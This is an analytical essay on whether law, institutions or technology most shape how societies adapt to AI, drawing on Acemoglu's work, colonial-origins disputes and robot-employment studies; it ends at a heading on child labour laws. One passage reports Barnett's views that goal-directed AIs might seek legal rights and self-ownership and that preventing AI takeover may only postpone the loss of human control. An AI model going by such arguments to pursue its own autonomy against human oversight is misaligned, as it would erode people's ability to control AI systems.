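# Law, institutions and technology as levers for adapting to powerful AI

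## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Historians, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much laws, institutions and technology each shape a society's development. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this a practical question, because governments and charities with limited resources can try to influence which AI systems engineers build or work on the rules under which people will live with those systems. One view is that societies shape their future mainly through laws, institutions and customs, and only secondarily through the technologies they build. Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation devoted to AI for the common good, holds this view and expects, in *AI’s development still depends on all of us*, that the rules on AI's use will matter more than AI itself. Marina Gorbis, a social scientist who directs the Institute for the Future, wrote in *We can create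 a great future* (2023) that how the spread of AI changes people's lives depends less on technical innovations than on policies and institutions.

In this debate, institutions are the rules that structure economic and political life and whatever enforces those rules. They include laws, courts, property rights, regulators and elections. Norms, which the claim calls "customs", are shared expectations about acceptable conduct that people enforce through approval and disapproval rather than in court. Technology means tools, machines and software, and the knowledge needed to make them. Adaptation is any change in society that reduces the harm or increases the benefit from a given AI capability once it is available. A lever is something people can deliberately change to alter an outcome. Rainfall affects the harvest but is not a lever, because farmers cannot change it. A statute that nobody will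 enforce is not a lever either, because passing it has no effect.

These borders are not sharp. Laws often begin as norms that judges and legislators later codify, as *Law and the Language of the Future* (Cambridge University Press, 2021) describes. The line between law and technology is harder to draw. Joshua Fairfield's *Can Law Keep Up?* calls law a social technology that humans built out of cooperative fictions such as firms, nations and money. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and colleagues, likewise counts markets, states and bureaucracies as social technologies. That vocabulary is useful for some purposes, but if law is a technology, it makes no sense to ask whether law matters more than technology. The claim can be debated only under the narrower definition.

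Customs raise a different difficulty, because a custom can strongly affect how people live and still be a poor lever for deliberate change. The word "shape" in the claim doesn't distinguish between having an effect and being a useful lever. *The choice transition*, an essay on whether humanity has ever steered its own course, points out that people made cheese long before they knew about bacteria, and kept taboos without knowing what the taboos protected them from. Such customs shaped lives for centuries although nobody had designed them.

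### Four questions that the claim runs together

Someone who says that law matters more than technology may be answering any of these:

- Which technologies do people invent, and when?
- Do people use them, and where?
- Who gains from them, and who bears the costs?
- Can a society reverse the result if it turns out badly?

The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* credits the invention of AI mainly to institutions. It argues that public policy and human decisions produced AI, and that people who describe it as a runaway force forget their own part in creating it. In *Technological determinism is wrong*, Lelia Green, a scholar of technology and culture, similarly begins the history of the personal computer with the Second World War and the Cold War, rather than with entrepreneurs such as Alan Sugar, whose company Amstrad turned the computer into a consumer good and with whom the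 usual story begins. Fear of a rival power led governments to invest on an unprecedented scale, and the US Department of Defense paid for experiments in getting large stand-alone computers to exchange data. This history is good evidence that institutions affect *when* an invention arrives and who gets it first, but weaker evidence that nobody would ever have networked computers without the Cold War.

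The question of how a technology is used is easier to separate out, because places with access to the same machines can have different rules. AEI's *Human by Law* gives the example of Rhode Island, which requires grocery stores to staff at least one checkout for every three self-checkouts. The law limits how many self-checkouts a store can run without hiring a cashier, though the state's legislators had no influence over the machine's invention.

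Dhar's main example of who gains from new technology is the Industrial Revolution, which brought 80-hour weeks in dangerous factories until labour movements won the weekend, safety laws and a ban on child labour. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* raises the same issue about AI, arguing that the value it generates could go into weakening workers' position or into new forms of collective governance. The economist Daron Acemoglu has built a framework around this division. Dhar's history is suggestive, but labour laws were not the only cause of shorter hours. Machines also made each hour of work more productive over the same period, which made it easier to shorten the working week.

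Reversibility gets the least attention of the four. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argued about it in February 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread he started in 2020 on a forum for effective altruists. Emre Kaplan, another user, wrote that the changes from AI would very likely be irreversible, so extra time to learn before training the most powerful systems was valuable. Barnett replied that every action is irreversible in a sense, large changes more so than small ones, and that a rule of delaying large changes would also have held back the industrial revolution. His reply is a fair objection to a general rule of delay, but it doesn't answer Kaplan's narrower point that people can still learn about AI while they wait.

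Laws may also be hard to reverse. The Civitas Institute, which is wary of early regulation, observes that legislators rarely repeal laws, whereas norms can shift. If that is right, a society that relies on law to correct a technology may find the correction hard to undo.

### Two opposed premises, one conclusion

People arrive at the claim from two directions, and the premises contradict each other.

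Some writers start from the power of institutions. Gorbis (2026), in *We need not focus so much on AI technology*, argues that a technology introduced into an economic and political system will produce the outcomes for which that system provides incentives. As evidence, she says that she and others expected the web, mobile devices and social platforms to spread power and knowledge widely, but that their overall effect was to centralise and polarise. She therefore wants attention on who owns, funds and regulates the "AI stack", from chips and data centres to the applications people use. Green goes further, calling technology "only ever a second-order factor" and culture always the key to change. On this view, law and custom are the main lever because they affect everything, including what engineers invent.

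Others start from the weakness of institutions. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that no society can forgo a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages, though "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". If societies cannot choose whether a technology is invented, they can still choose the legal and social setting it enters. In an April 2024 forum post, Barnett wrote that he expected even AIs with goals of their own to pursue them within existing institutions, by seeking legal rights, getting jobs and trading their labour for property, rather than by overthrowing governments. The setting he favours, described in his post *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), is one where humans bring such AIs into the legal system with rights such as self-ownership and the ability to make contracts. In more recent comments, he adds that preventing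 an AI takeover today may only postpone the loss of human control, and that a small number of people, not humanity as a whole, are deciding whether to develop AI.

Together these posts imply that the remaining choices lie in law, although Barnett argues for the parts separately. He is also skeptical of regulation. In the same April 2024 post, he wrote that he could hardly name one technology that society clearly underregulates. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied with synthetic biology and gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous). Barnett is interested in the law of property and personhood, so he and a regulator could both say "law is the main lever" and want nearly opposite statutes.

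Other writers see a strong technological trend but leave room for political choice. *Human agency at stake* treats automation as inevitable in human history but argues that inequality in how people apply it, rather than automation itself, limits human agency. *Water Above the Ocean* supports getting advanced technology to everyone sooner, but also holds that AI will go better under liberal democracies that pass wise laws about critical risks.

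Barnett and colleagues also write that certain social structures, and not only technologies, must emerge at given stages of development. If societies have no more say over their social structures than over their inventions, law can't be a lever either. The second group's argument therefore works only if the inevitability of an invention doesn't extend to all its consequences.

### Determinism, social construction and Lessig's four regulators

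Technological determinism refers to views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (2020), Ibo van de Poel splits it into two assumptions, that technology develops autonomously, by its own laws and with hardly any room for human choice, and that its impact on society is fixed. As van de Poel reads them, Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger held both. But the assumptions are separable, and the argument from inevitable invention depends on this because it accepts autonomous development and denies fixed impact.

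According to the opposing tradition, the social construction of technology, social groups and their choices decide what a technology becomes and does. In the sociologist Wiebe Bijker's model, groups interpret the same artefact differently, each interpretation suggests a different path for development, and the path taken depends on whose interpretation wins. Gorbis and Green are close to this view. Van de Poel objects that Bijker's model does not treat what is technically feasible at a given time as an independent factor. He prefers a third position, co-evolution, in which neither technology nor society determines the other, and some technologies become very hard to change once organisations, investments and habits have grown up around them. Co-evolution seems the most plausible of the three as a description, but van de Poel admits that its accuracy is hard to demonstrate, and it is not enough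 on its own to decide whether to act through law, institutions or technology.

Determinist assumptions can enter an argument unnoticed. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that people who treat artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most intellectual work) as a given turn one possible policy outcome into a constraint on all other policy. Van de Poel's list of determinist sayings includes that we will need to adapt to new technological realities, so some readers distrust the word "adaptation". As defined above, adaptation covers what people do once the capability has arrived, whether or not its arrival was inevitable.

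The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig complicated the contrast between law and technology by treating both as regulators of conduct. *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) lists four regulators: law, norms, markets and architecture, meaning the built or technical features of the world. Lessig uses smoking as an example. The law forbids selling cigarettes to minors, and norms lead a passenger to ask before smoking in someone else's car. Price limits how much people smoke. The cigarette's design also affects smoking, since a strong smell restricts where people can smoke it and added nicotine makes it harder to quit. On the internet the architecture is software, so programmers regulate users whether or not they intend to.

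In Lessig's scheme, technology governs behaviour as well as being governed. Law can also work through markets, norms and architecture. A legislature can tax cigarettes, fund a campaign that makes smoking unfashionable, or cap the nicotine. Suppose a statute requires every AI agent (a system that acts toward a goal with little step-by-step direction) to have a built-in spending limit. The limit would be architecture required by law. For the claim about levers, it is sensible to classify such cases by who could have decided otherwise. The lever was law if a legislature imposed the limit, and design if a company added it unprompted.

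### What "main" could mean

Even when the other terms are settled, "main" is ambiguous. Suppose, for example, that a country's welfare, measured on an agreed scale, depends on whether its technology is old or new and whether its law is weak or strong.

| | Weak law | Strong law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old technology | 100 | 110 |
| New technology | 105 | 160 |

Strengthening the law adds 10 points if the country has the old technology and 55 if it has the new one. Adopting the new technology adds 5 points under weak law and 50 under strong law. A country that makes both changes gains 60 points, of which law contributes 10 if it changed first and 55 if the technology came first. The order matters because 45 of the points appear only when both are present (160 less the 100 at the start, the 10 from law alone and the 5 from technology alone). Averaging over the two orders gives 32.5 points to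 law and 27.5 to technology, but this split is a convention and doesn't show how much each one caused.

Researchers often ask instead which factor explains most of the variation between countries. The answer depends on which countries they happen to look at:

- With countries spread evenly over the four cells, law accounts for about 46% of the variance in welfare and technology for about 33%, with the rest due to the combination.
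- If nine countries in ten have strong law, and half of each group has the new technology, technology accounts for about 79% and law for about 14%.
- If every country has the new technology, law accounts for all of it.

The effect of law in any given country is the same in these cases. Even in the second, where law looks unimportant, a weak-law country with the new technology would gain 55 points by strengthening its law. Law will tend to look more important when countries are compared at one date, because technologies spread across borders more easily than legal systems do. Comparisons across centuries will tend to make technology look more important.

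A factor can also explain much of the variation in outcomes without being one that people can change. Suppose no country can keep the new technology out, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe's work on military and economic competition would roughly predict for technologies that confer a large advantage. Law is then the only lever, and strong law raises the outcome from 105 to 160, even though it would add just 10 points without the technology. Suppose instead that a weak-law country cannot reform its law because a powerful industry blocks every bill. Technology is then the only lever, and it adds 5 points. It is therefore consistent to believe that technology is the greater force in history and still spend a career on law.

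Some disagreement about "main" also comes from confusing the size of a change with its quality. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) compare AI to the steam engine. They think that once people have built AI into their lives, businesses and governments, society could be as unrecognisable to us as the modern world would be to a preindustrial farmer. They still want to separate the problems of the technology from those of the economic system around it. A technology might cause most of the upheaval while law determines whether people are glad of it.

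### What would count as a test

danah boyd, a researcher on technology and society, suggests a workable standard in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2024). A new technology makes some futures easier to reach and others harder, and she treats laws in the same way, including in their habit of producing results that their authors did not foresee. Applied to the table, an effort with a one-in-ten chance of bringing strong law to a country with the new technology is worth 5.5 points in expectation. This puts law and technology on one scale, but it also means that a single country's history settles very little, since an unlikely outcome may simply have happened.

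Better tests take the four questions one at a time. If law governs use, places with the same machines but different rules should show lasting differences in how they use them, beyond a few years' delay. If institutions govern who gains, wages and ownership should differ between places with the same technology but different rules. The test for invention is stricter, because a country that bans a technology and later buys it from abroad has only delayed its adoption. Testing reversibility requires cases where a society adopted something valuable and then gave it up. Gorbis in effect predicts that a European AI stack might favour applications that strengthen workers and social cohesion, while China's might develop with the state as a larger owner and regulator. If applications in Europe, China and the United States end up much alike despite different ownership and rules, that would count against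 her.

These comparisons are all observational. Countries with strong law are often richer and better educated, and either wealth or education could produce their higher welfare. Causation can also run from technology to law, as it may have in Dhar's example, since factories brought together the workers who then organised for factory laws.

A less obvious problem is that we rarely see all four combinations of weak or strong law with old or new technology. Dhar observes that each time the technology arrived before the rules. If he is right, a typical country goes from 100 to 105 with the new technology, and then to 160 with the stronger law. An observer would credit technology with 5 points and law with 55. But legislators seldom write rules for a machine that nobody has built, so the combination of strong law and old technology is missing. Without it, the observer cannot tell whether the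 same legal effort would have added 10 points on its own, or 50.

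## How institutions decide who gains from a technology

In the two-by-two example above, law and technology were hard to separate because most of the gain appeared only when a country had both. MIT economist Daron Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. His *Nobel Lecture* (2025) combines a model in which rules and inventions jointly determine who gets what with statistical evidence from former European colonies. He uses "institutions" roughly as defined earlier.

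### The frontier model

Acemoglu's model has two groups, the rich and the poor. Depending on the period, the rich may be landowners, colonists, or owners of capital together with managers and highly skilled workers. On a graph with the welfare of the poor on the horizontal axis and the welfare of the rich on the vertical one, each combination of policies and machines is a point, and the utility-technology possibilities frontier is roughly the outer edge of those points. Technology can vary along this frontier, whereas many frontiers of this kind take it as fixed. A society can move toward points that favor the rich by weakening unions, or by investing in automation, which raises the return on the machines that the rich own.

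A reform can change how people divide income, which is a move along the frontier, or how much income there is to divide, which is a shift of the frontier. Reforms often do both, and the rich can gain from one that makes the country as a whole poorer.

In Acemoglu's model, owners supply a fixed amount of capital, workers choose how hard to work, and the rich can seize a share of wages through coercion, monopoly or violations of property rights. The table below applies the parameter values from his illustration to an economy in which wages make up half of output. Workers' welfare is the pay they keep minus what their effort costs them.

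| Share of wages seized | Output | Welfare of the rich | Welfare of workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1.17 | 1.05 | 0.06 |

Seizing half of wages makes the rich 19% better off, but it lowers workers' welfare by 60% and output by a fifth, because people work less when they keep less. If the rich instead collected the same 0.19 through a fixed tax that did not depend on how much anyone worked, workers would keep 0.31 rather than 0.20, so the fixed tax is a move along the frontier while seizing wages is an inward shift.

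Above 50%, the rich lose too, which is one reason the frontier bends backward at its ends. A sensible ruling group would stop at 50%, but it may be unable to promise this credibly. Workers and investors who expect the rulers to take more later will put in less effort and money now, which economists call the holdup problem. Limits on rulers can therefore make the rulers richer. As an example, Acemoglu cites Douglass North and Barry Weingast's argument that England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89 helped the economy because the government could now credibly promise to repay its loans.

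The choice of technology can also change the shape of the frontier. If inventors work only on automation, firms give machines some tasks that people would do more productively, and total output falls. In the model, developers choose the technology that yields the most output net of development costs. A government subsidy makes capital-intensive technology cheaper to develop, and so does a bias toward it among researchers, which Acemoglu attributes to their priorities or "vision". The two effects multiply, so a subsidy that cuts the cost by a fifth and a bias that cuts it by a quarter leave it at 60% of its original level.

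That institutions and ideology influence which machines people build, as well as who profits from them, is an assumption of this model rather than a finding. The bias term is a particular problem because nobody can observe it directly, and a suitable value could explain almost any technology after the fact. Acemoglu has better evidence that norms affect the division of income. In a study with Alex He and Daniel le Maire, he found that chief executives influenced by ideas of shareholder value, often learned at business school, pay lower wages.

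### Why powerful groups refuse better technology

If the rich in the table are seizing half of wages, a reform that ends the practice would raise output by 26% but reduce their own welfare from 1.19 to 1.00. They will block it unless someone can compensate them. Acemoglu calls this the "economic losers" mechanism, and one of his examples comes from South Africa. In the second half of the nineteenth century, many Black farmers there were taking advantage of new markets. British and Dutch colonists did not want the competition, and they knew that successful farmers would not work cheaply on European-owned farms and mines, so they took land from the Black population.

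Compensation may not be enough if the reform also threatens the elite's hold on power. Suppose the rich could end the seizures and then tax workers by a fixed amount, up to one third in Acemoglu's illustration. Their welfare would rise to 1.33. But if they lost power after the first period, they would also lose the tax, and their welfare would fall to 1.00. An elite that cares about the future almost as much as the present would refuse the reform if the chance of losing power exceeded about 43%. An impatient elite would accept more risk, because the gain comes before any loss of power. Acemoglu points out that, oddly, more forward-looking rulers can therefore be more hostile to change.

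He uses this "political losers" mechanism to explain why industrial technology spread unevenly. Officials in the Russian and Habsburg empires saw railways and factories as a source of revolution. Friedrich von Gentz, a senior Habsburg official, did not want the masses to become prosperous and independent, and asked, "How could we otherwise rule over them?" Workers can also resist machines, as England's handloom weavers did, but the government crushed their opposition.

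A new technology can therefore widen the gap between previously similar countries. Before industrialisation, bad rules did a country relatively little harm, since there were no factories for it to miss out on. Acemoglu calls such moments critical junctures. They make institutions more valuable, as the new technology did for strong law in the earlier example. He also thinks they can improve or worsen institutions, depending on where a country starts.

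### What Acemoglu says about AI

Acemoglu places AI at the end of a sequence that began around 1980. In the United States, deregulation, better-organised business lobbies and weaker unions shifted bargaining power from workers to firms, and it became more acceptable for managers to hold down wages to benefit shareholders. He treats this as a move along the frontier. Companies then tilted the frontier by developing digital technologies that favoured the groups that had already gained. He and Pascual Restrepo estimate that automation's uneven effects on different groups of workers account for 50–70% of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980.

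He thinks AI could extend this trend or reverse it. If companies use AI to make workers more productive, the frontier moves outward and both groups can gain. If they use it for "excessive automation", especially before the systems are ready to replace people, the frontier moves inward and most workers lose badly. He regards AI as a possible critical juncture and concludes that the choice of institutions matters more than usual.

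The inward shift Acemoglu described in his December 2024 lecture depends on AI doing some tasks worse than the people it replaces. That will happen less often as AI improves. The concern about distribution would remain, because AI that does every task well could still transfer income from workers to owners.

Acemoglu's account of the earlier digital period has also drawn criticism. *Power and Progress* (2023), his history of technology with Simon Johnson, blames digital tools for much of the recent rise in inequality. *Book review*, a largely negative assessment by the economics writer Noah Smith, cites Acemoglu's own study with Restrepo. That study found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages, but that investment in information technology generally had either no effect or a positive one. AI is closer to information technology than to industrial robots, so this is a serious problem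 for extrapolating from earlier digital tools to AI. It is less of a problem for the claim that institutions matter, which doesn't require any particular technology to have been harmful.

### Settler mortality and the rule of law

Countries with better institutions are richer, but this alone doesn't show that institutions made them rich. Economists deal with this by looking for an instrument, a factor that affected institutions and affects today's income only through institutions. In 2001, Acemoglu, Johnson and James Robinson proposed using the death rate from disease that European settlers would have faced in each colony.

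On this account, few Europeans settled where mortality was high, and colonial powers set up "extractive" institutions there to take resources and labour from the local population. Where many Europeans settled, they obtained property rights and a political voice. Both kinds of institution tended to persist after independence. According to Acemoglu, the authorities tried to exploit settlers too, but settlers could move away to open land, and officials were unwilling to treat Europeans as brutally as they treated indigenous people. He therefore does not attribute the settlers' rights simply to good laws they brought with them. He uses "secure property rights" to mean rights for a broad section of society. Barbados did not meet this definition because, although planters held their estates securely, most people on the island were enslaved and did not own even their own labour.

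The lecture repeats the calculation with recent data, measuring institutions by the World Bank's Rule of Law index, on which most countries score between −2 and 2. When the natural logarithm of settler mortality is one unit higher (about 2.7 times as many deaths), the rule-of-law score is on average 0.41 points lower and log income per head is 0.61 lower. If mortality affects income only through institutions, the effect of one index point on log income is 0.61 divided by 0.41, or about 1.5. This means that one extra point multiplies income per head by about 4.5. The standard error of the 1.5 estimate is 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval for the income multiple runs from roughly 2.9 to 6.9.

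Acemoglu reports an R-squared of 0.51 and says that institutional differences can account for perhaps as much as 51% of the variation in prosperity. In a footnote, he warns that an R-squared from this procedure is not the share of variation that the instrumented variable explains, so it doesn't show that 51% is due to history. The first-stage figure is easier to interpret and suggests that 41% of the variation in current institutions among former colonies may have colonial roots. Any such share depends on which countries are in the sample, as the earlier example showed.

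The same method links one extra point on the rule-of-law index to about 1.9 times the total factor productivity, the part of output that equipment and education do not explain. It also links the extra point to a larger share of advanced products in exports. If the estimates are right, institutions affect how well countries use technologies already invented elsewhere.

Without the instrument, an extra index point goes with about 2.5 times the income, which is less than the instrumental estimate of 4.5. If the main problem with the simple estimate were that wealth improves institutions, using the instrument should have lowered it. One explanation is that the index measures institutions imprecisely, which makes the simple estimate too low. Another is that settler mortality affects income in ways other than through institutions, in which case 4.5 is too high.

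### Are the mortality figures good enough?

Albouy (2012), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, challenged the mortality estimates used in the original 2001 study, which measured institutions by the risk that a government would expropriate investors. The lecture uses the same estimates. Only 28 of the 64 countries have a mortality rate from within their own borders. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson gave the other 36 a rate from somewhere they judged to have similar diseases.

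Some of these assignments are hard to defend. Three French campaigns in western Mali supplied the rates for seven countries, including Angola and Uganda. Mali's rate is 2,940 deaths per thousand soldiers a year, which can exceed 1,000 because it assumes that the army keeps replacing the dead. It comes from a yellow fever epidemic that killed 49% of one force in two months, multiplied by six to give an annual rate. The rates for 16 Latin American countries are based on 19 deaths in a study of bishops. The bishops' death rates were multiplied by 4.25 to match those of French soldiers in Mexico. Hong Kong's rate of 14.9 comes from a British force campaigning near Beijing, while soldiers stationed in Hong Kong in the 1840s died at a rate of 285.

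Albouy argues that these errors favour the hypothesis, whereas random errors would only add noise. Soldiers on campaign died of disease far more often than soldiers in barracks because they had worse water, food and shelter. The data use barracks rates for the United States and Canada, and campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor. When he drops the borrowed rates and adjusts for the type of source, the first-stage slope falls from −0.61 to −0.35 and is no longer statistically significant. (These slopes are on the expropriation scale, so they can't be compared with the lecture's −0.41.) With such a weak first stage, the estimated effect of institutions on income could be almost anything. Some of his corrected estimates imply that Mexico, given US property rights, would be more than 40 times as rich as the United States.

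In *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2011), the original team agreed that the highest mortality rates may be too high. They cap them at 250 per thousand, which a leading nineteenth-century authority gave as the maximum in the unhealthiest places. They report that the cap strengthens their results, which hold even when every country Albouy objects to is removed. They call it arbitrary to discard almost 60% of the sample, and say that his result depends heavily on Gambia, whose institutions have an unusually favourable score. They also reject his division between campaigns and barracks, arguing that colonial soldiers did much the same things in both. Albouy considers the cap ad hoc because it removes much of the variation within Africa.

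Auer (2007), in another comment titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, tried to avoid relying on the disputed records by predicting mortality from a geographic model of disease. The model predicts the recorded rates, which suggests that they aren't just noise. But it can't rule out that geography affects income in other ways.

Albouy has the better case on the individual countries. But he accepts that West Africa and the Caribbean were clearly unhealthy for Europeans, and the cap keeps that broad contrast while discarding the least believable numbers. So the evidence is mostly a comparison between a few regions where Europeans settled in large numbers and many where they did not. These regions differ in more than their laws. Albouy writes that in Canada, New Zealand and the United States, Europeans "imported their entire civilization".

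### Did settlers bring laws or schooling?

The main objection in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues, 2004) is that settlers also brought their knowledge and skills, which economists call human capital. Settler mortality has a correlation of −0.73 with years of schooling in 2000, but only −0.54 and −0.51 with two standard measures of institutions. When Glaeser and colleagues use instrumental variables for both schooling and limits on executive power, schooling predicts income and the limits do not. Over five-year steps, more schooling tended to come before better political institutions, but better institutions did not come before faster growth in schooling.

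They caution that Europeans brought many things and that the instrument can't identify which of them mattered. Settler mortality also correlates with malaria risk today (0.67), and malaria could hold back an economy whatever its laws.

Ten years later, Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson (2014), in *Institutions, Human Capital and Development*, replied that schooling should be treated the same way as institutions, and looked only at differences in education that have historical causes. The effect of institutions remained, while the effect of schooling shrank to about what studies of individual workers' pay would predict. Earlier estimates were, by their account, four to five times larger. This is a good but not conclusive reason to doubt the large schooling effects. Studies of pay measure how education benefits the person who receives it, and would miss any benefit to others from having educated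 neighbours, voters and officials.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Glaeser and colleagues use "institutions" to mean constraints on government, and their favourite example is Korea. Both halves were dictatorships until 1980, with similarly poor scores for limits on the executive. The South's rulers chose capitalism and secure property, and by 1980 its income per head was $1,589, against $768 in the North. Glaeser and colleagues conclude that policy caused the growth and that political institutions improved afterwards. But Acemoglu's definition and the one used here both include property rights, even those granted by a dictator, and Acemoglu's also includes public education. On the broad definition, Korea is one of the better cases for the power of rules, since the two halves had been a single country, though it gives little support to the idea that democracy or limited government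 must come before growth.

Korea also matters for what people can deliberately change. If dictators can make property secure when they choose to, a poor country might improve its rules without rebuilding its political system, but the next dictator can take that security away.

### British wages in the Industrial Revolution

Income per head is an average, so none of this shows who gained *within* a country. *Power and Progress* addresses that question mostly through history, with Britain as its central case. The standard figures come from the economic historian Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009). Output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Relative to output per worker, wages had fallen to 77% of their 1780 level by 1840. By 1900, more than a working lifetime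 later, they had recovered to about 90%.

Acemoglu and Johnson explain the early period through both technology and power. Textile machines replaced skilled workers, who had no vote and little freedom to organise. They argue that the later recovery came because railways, steamships and telegraphs created new kinds of work, and because workers gained enough influence, through unions, votes and laws such as the Factory Acts, to claim a share of the gains.

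The dates fit the technological explanation better than the political one. Parliament lifted its ban on trade unions in 1824, but wages lagged behind output for at least another 15 years. Few working men could vote before 1867, and unions did not have a secure legal position until 1871. If wages stopped lagging around 1840, as Allen's figures suggest, the reforms of 1867 and 1871 came too late to have started the change, although they may have kept it going. The railway boom of the 1840s came at about the right time.

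That doesn't establish that railways and telegraphs were the cause. Smith calls the book's account of steamships and telegraphs "a claim without evidence". He asks how anyone knows that the telegraph created more work for operators than it took from messengers, and why it should have helped workers when the book attributes inequality to modern communications. Answering him would require counting the tasks each invention created and destroyed, without looking at wages first. Otherwise a technology could count as worker-friendly under the theory simply because wages rose after it arrived.

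His best evidence comes from Asia. Chinese garment workers used descendants of the same British machines, and their wages rose very fast. In Bangladesh, which also specialises in clothing, incomes have tripled since 1990. So power looms don't always hold down wages. Acemoglu and Johnson could accept this, since they deny that a machine has fixed effects. But neither of their explanations fits the Chinese case well, because the machines automated work and China has no independent unions. Rapid growth and competition for labour seem to have raised pay without new kinds of machine or much organised worker power.

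Allen himself offers a different explanation. New technology increased the demand for capital, so profits took a larger share of income, and owners saved and invested those profits. Wages could keep pace with output only after enough capital had accumulated. If he is right, the pause would have ended even without political reform or a shift to different kinds of machines, though the reforms could have shortened it.

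The effects of other changes in law and technology are hard to separate. Parliament repealed the tariffs on imported grain in 1846, and in later decades railways and steamships brought cheap grain from North America. Repeal and cheaper transport would each have helped British workers less without the other. Institutions probably affected how much these workers gained, but the wage figures alone can't show how much of the recovery was due to institutions.

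These doubts weaken the book's proposal to steer inventors toward technology that helps workers more than its proposal to change how the income from technology is divided. A government can strengthen unions or labour law, or tax the winners, without predicting what will be invented. To steer invention, it has to judge in advance which machines will create more work than they destroy, and economists still disagree about whether the telegraph did.

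## What happened where the same technology met different rules

Comparing places that used similar machines under different rules is a better test than looking at British wages, as long as the comparison accounts for other differences between the places, such as trade or industry mix.

### Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) compared local labour markets in the United States and estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. On average, each new robot in an area coincided with 5.6 fewer jobs there. In the published version (2020), the estimates are 0.2 percentage points and 0.42%.

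The method is designed to work without local robot counts. Surveys of robot suppliers record how many robots each industry in a country installs, and economists combine these figures with the mix of industries an area had at the start to predict its exposure. If carmakers nationwide add 100 robots per thousand of their workers and employ a tenth of an area's workforce, they add 10 robots per thousand workers to the area's exposure.

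In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to 402 German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. A boom in a German industry might raise both its robot purchases and its employment, so they used robot purchases by the same industries in seven other European countries to isolate the part of the increase in German purchases that came from better robots.

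The study found no detectable effect on total employment. The central estimate is a net gain of 0.3 jobs per robot, with 1.7 lost in manufacturing and 2.0 gained elsewhere, mostly in services that firms buy from other firms, such as IT, cleaning and security. The loss in manufacturing was about half the size of the American one.

The effect of robots on total employment probably did differ between Germany and the United States. The standard errors imply a 95% interval for Germany that runs from a loss of about 1.9 jobs per robot to a gain of about 2.5. A second way of calculating the errors widens this to between −4.0 and +4.6. Both intervals exclude the US loss of 5.6 jobs. The split between German sectors is less certain, because neither the manufacturing loss nor the gain elsewhere is significant at the 5% level with the standard errors that Dauth and colleagues prefer.

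### How much do unions and works councils explain?

Benkler, in *The Role of Technology in Political Economy*, writes that German manufacturing did not lose jobs despite having more robots, and credits the legally mandated role of unions. But in the 2021 version of their German study, Dauth and colleagues found that robots did reduce manufacturing employment in the areas more exposed to them. The losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions, which gives some support to Benkler's point about unions. Dauth and colleagues treat it as a hint that institutions matter.

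German works councils provide more direct evidence. A plant's employees elect the council, and the employer must consult it on matters such as dismissals. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (2025) links data on which plants adopted robots to the employment records of their workers. When a plant automated, existing workers were less likely to leave or lose their jobs if it had a works council. Older workers, who find it hardest to get a new job, benefited most. ZEW, the institute that published the study, reports in its summary *Technologisation* that robots lowered wages by about 3.5% for blue-collar workers in easily automated jobs, and that works councils prevented this.

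*Organized labor versus robots?* reports that, despite such protection, plants with works councils were no slower to adopt robots, bought better ones and trained their workers more. Employees decide whether to elect a council, and large, established plants are much more likely to have one, so part of the difference may be due to the type of plant. The protection was weaker where labour was scarce, because firms there already had their own reasons to keep workers.

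This doesn't easily explain why Germany had no net job loss. A works council can stop a car plant from dismissing a welder, but it doesn't make a nearby software or security firm hire more people, and hiring of that kind offset the losses. The new jobs came mainly from robots in the car industry, and Germany exports a lot of cars. When robots made car plants more productive, the plants could sell more abroad and buy more from local suppliers. An American area with less access to export markets might not have had the same gain, even under German labour law.

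Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across countries and also found no effect of robots on total employment. Dauth and colleagues cite that study as consistent with their own. If that is right, the United States is the unusual case, and German unions are not a sufficient explanation.

Institutions are more useful for explaining who lost out. Existing German manufacturing workers became more likely to stay at their original plant, often in a new and better-paid role. Dauth and colleagues suggest that dismissing people was costly for firms even when robots had taken over their tasks. The protection was still far from complete, and workers who were forced out of their plants lost significant earnings. Most of the adjustment fell on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing and started their careers in services instead. More of them went to college or university, so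 they may not have been worse off in the long run.

Benkler also describes a retail example from Bartholomew Watson's book *Barcode Empires*. Barcodes and scanners gave large retailers an advantage over small grocers, and chains grew in every country Watson studied. In the United States, the chains squeezed both workers and suppliers. In Denmark and Germany, they shared the gains with both, while in Britain and France workers gained but suppliers lost. Benkler attributes these differences to the political coalitions retailers needed to deal with labour law and local zoning. This is a historical interpretation, with no estimate of how much each rule mattered, but it is consistent with the claim that institutions affect who benefits from a technology.

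### Child labour laws

Two well-known studies in economic history suggest that child labour laws did much less than Dhar's history implies when it credits labour movements with the ban on child labour.

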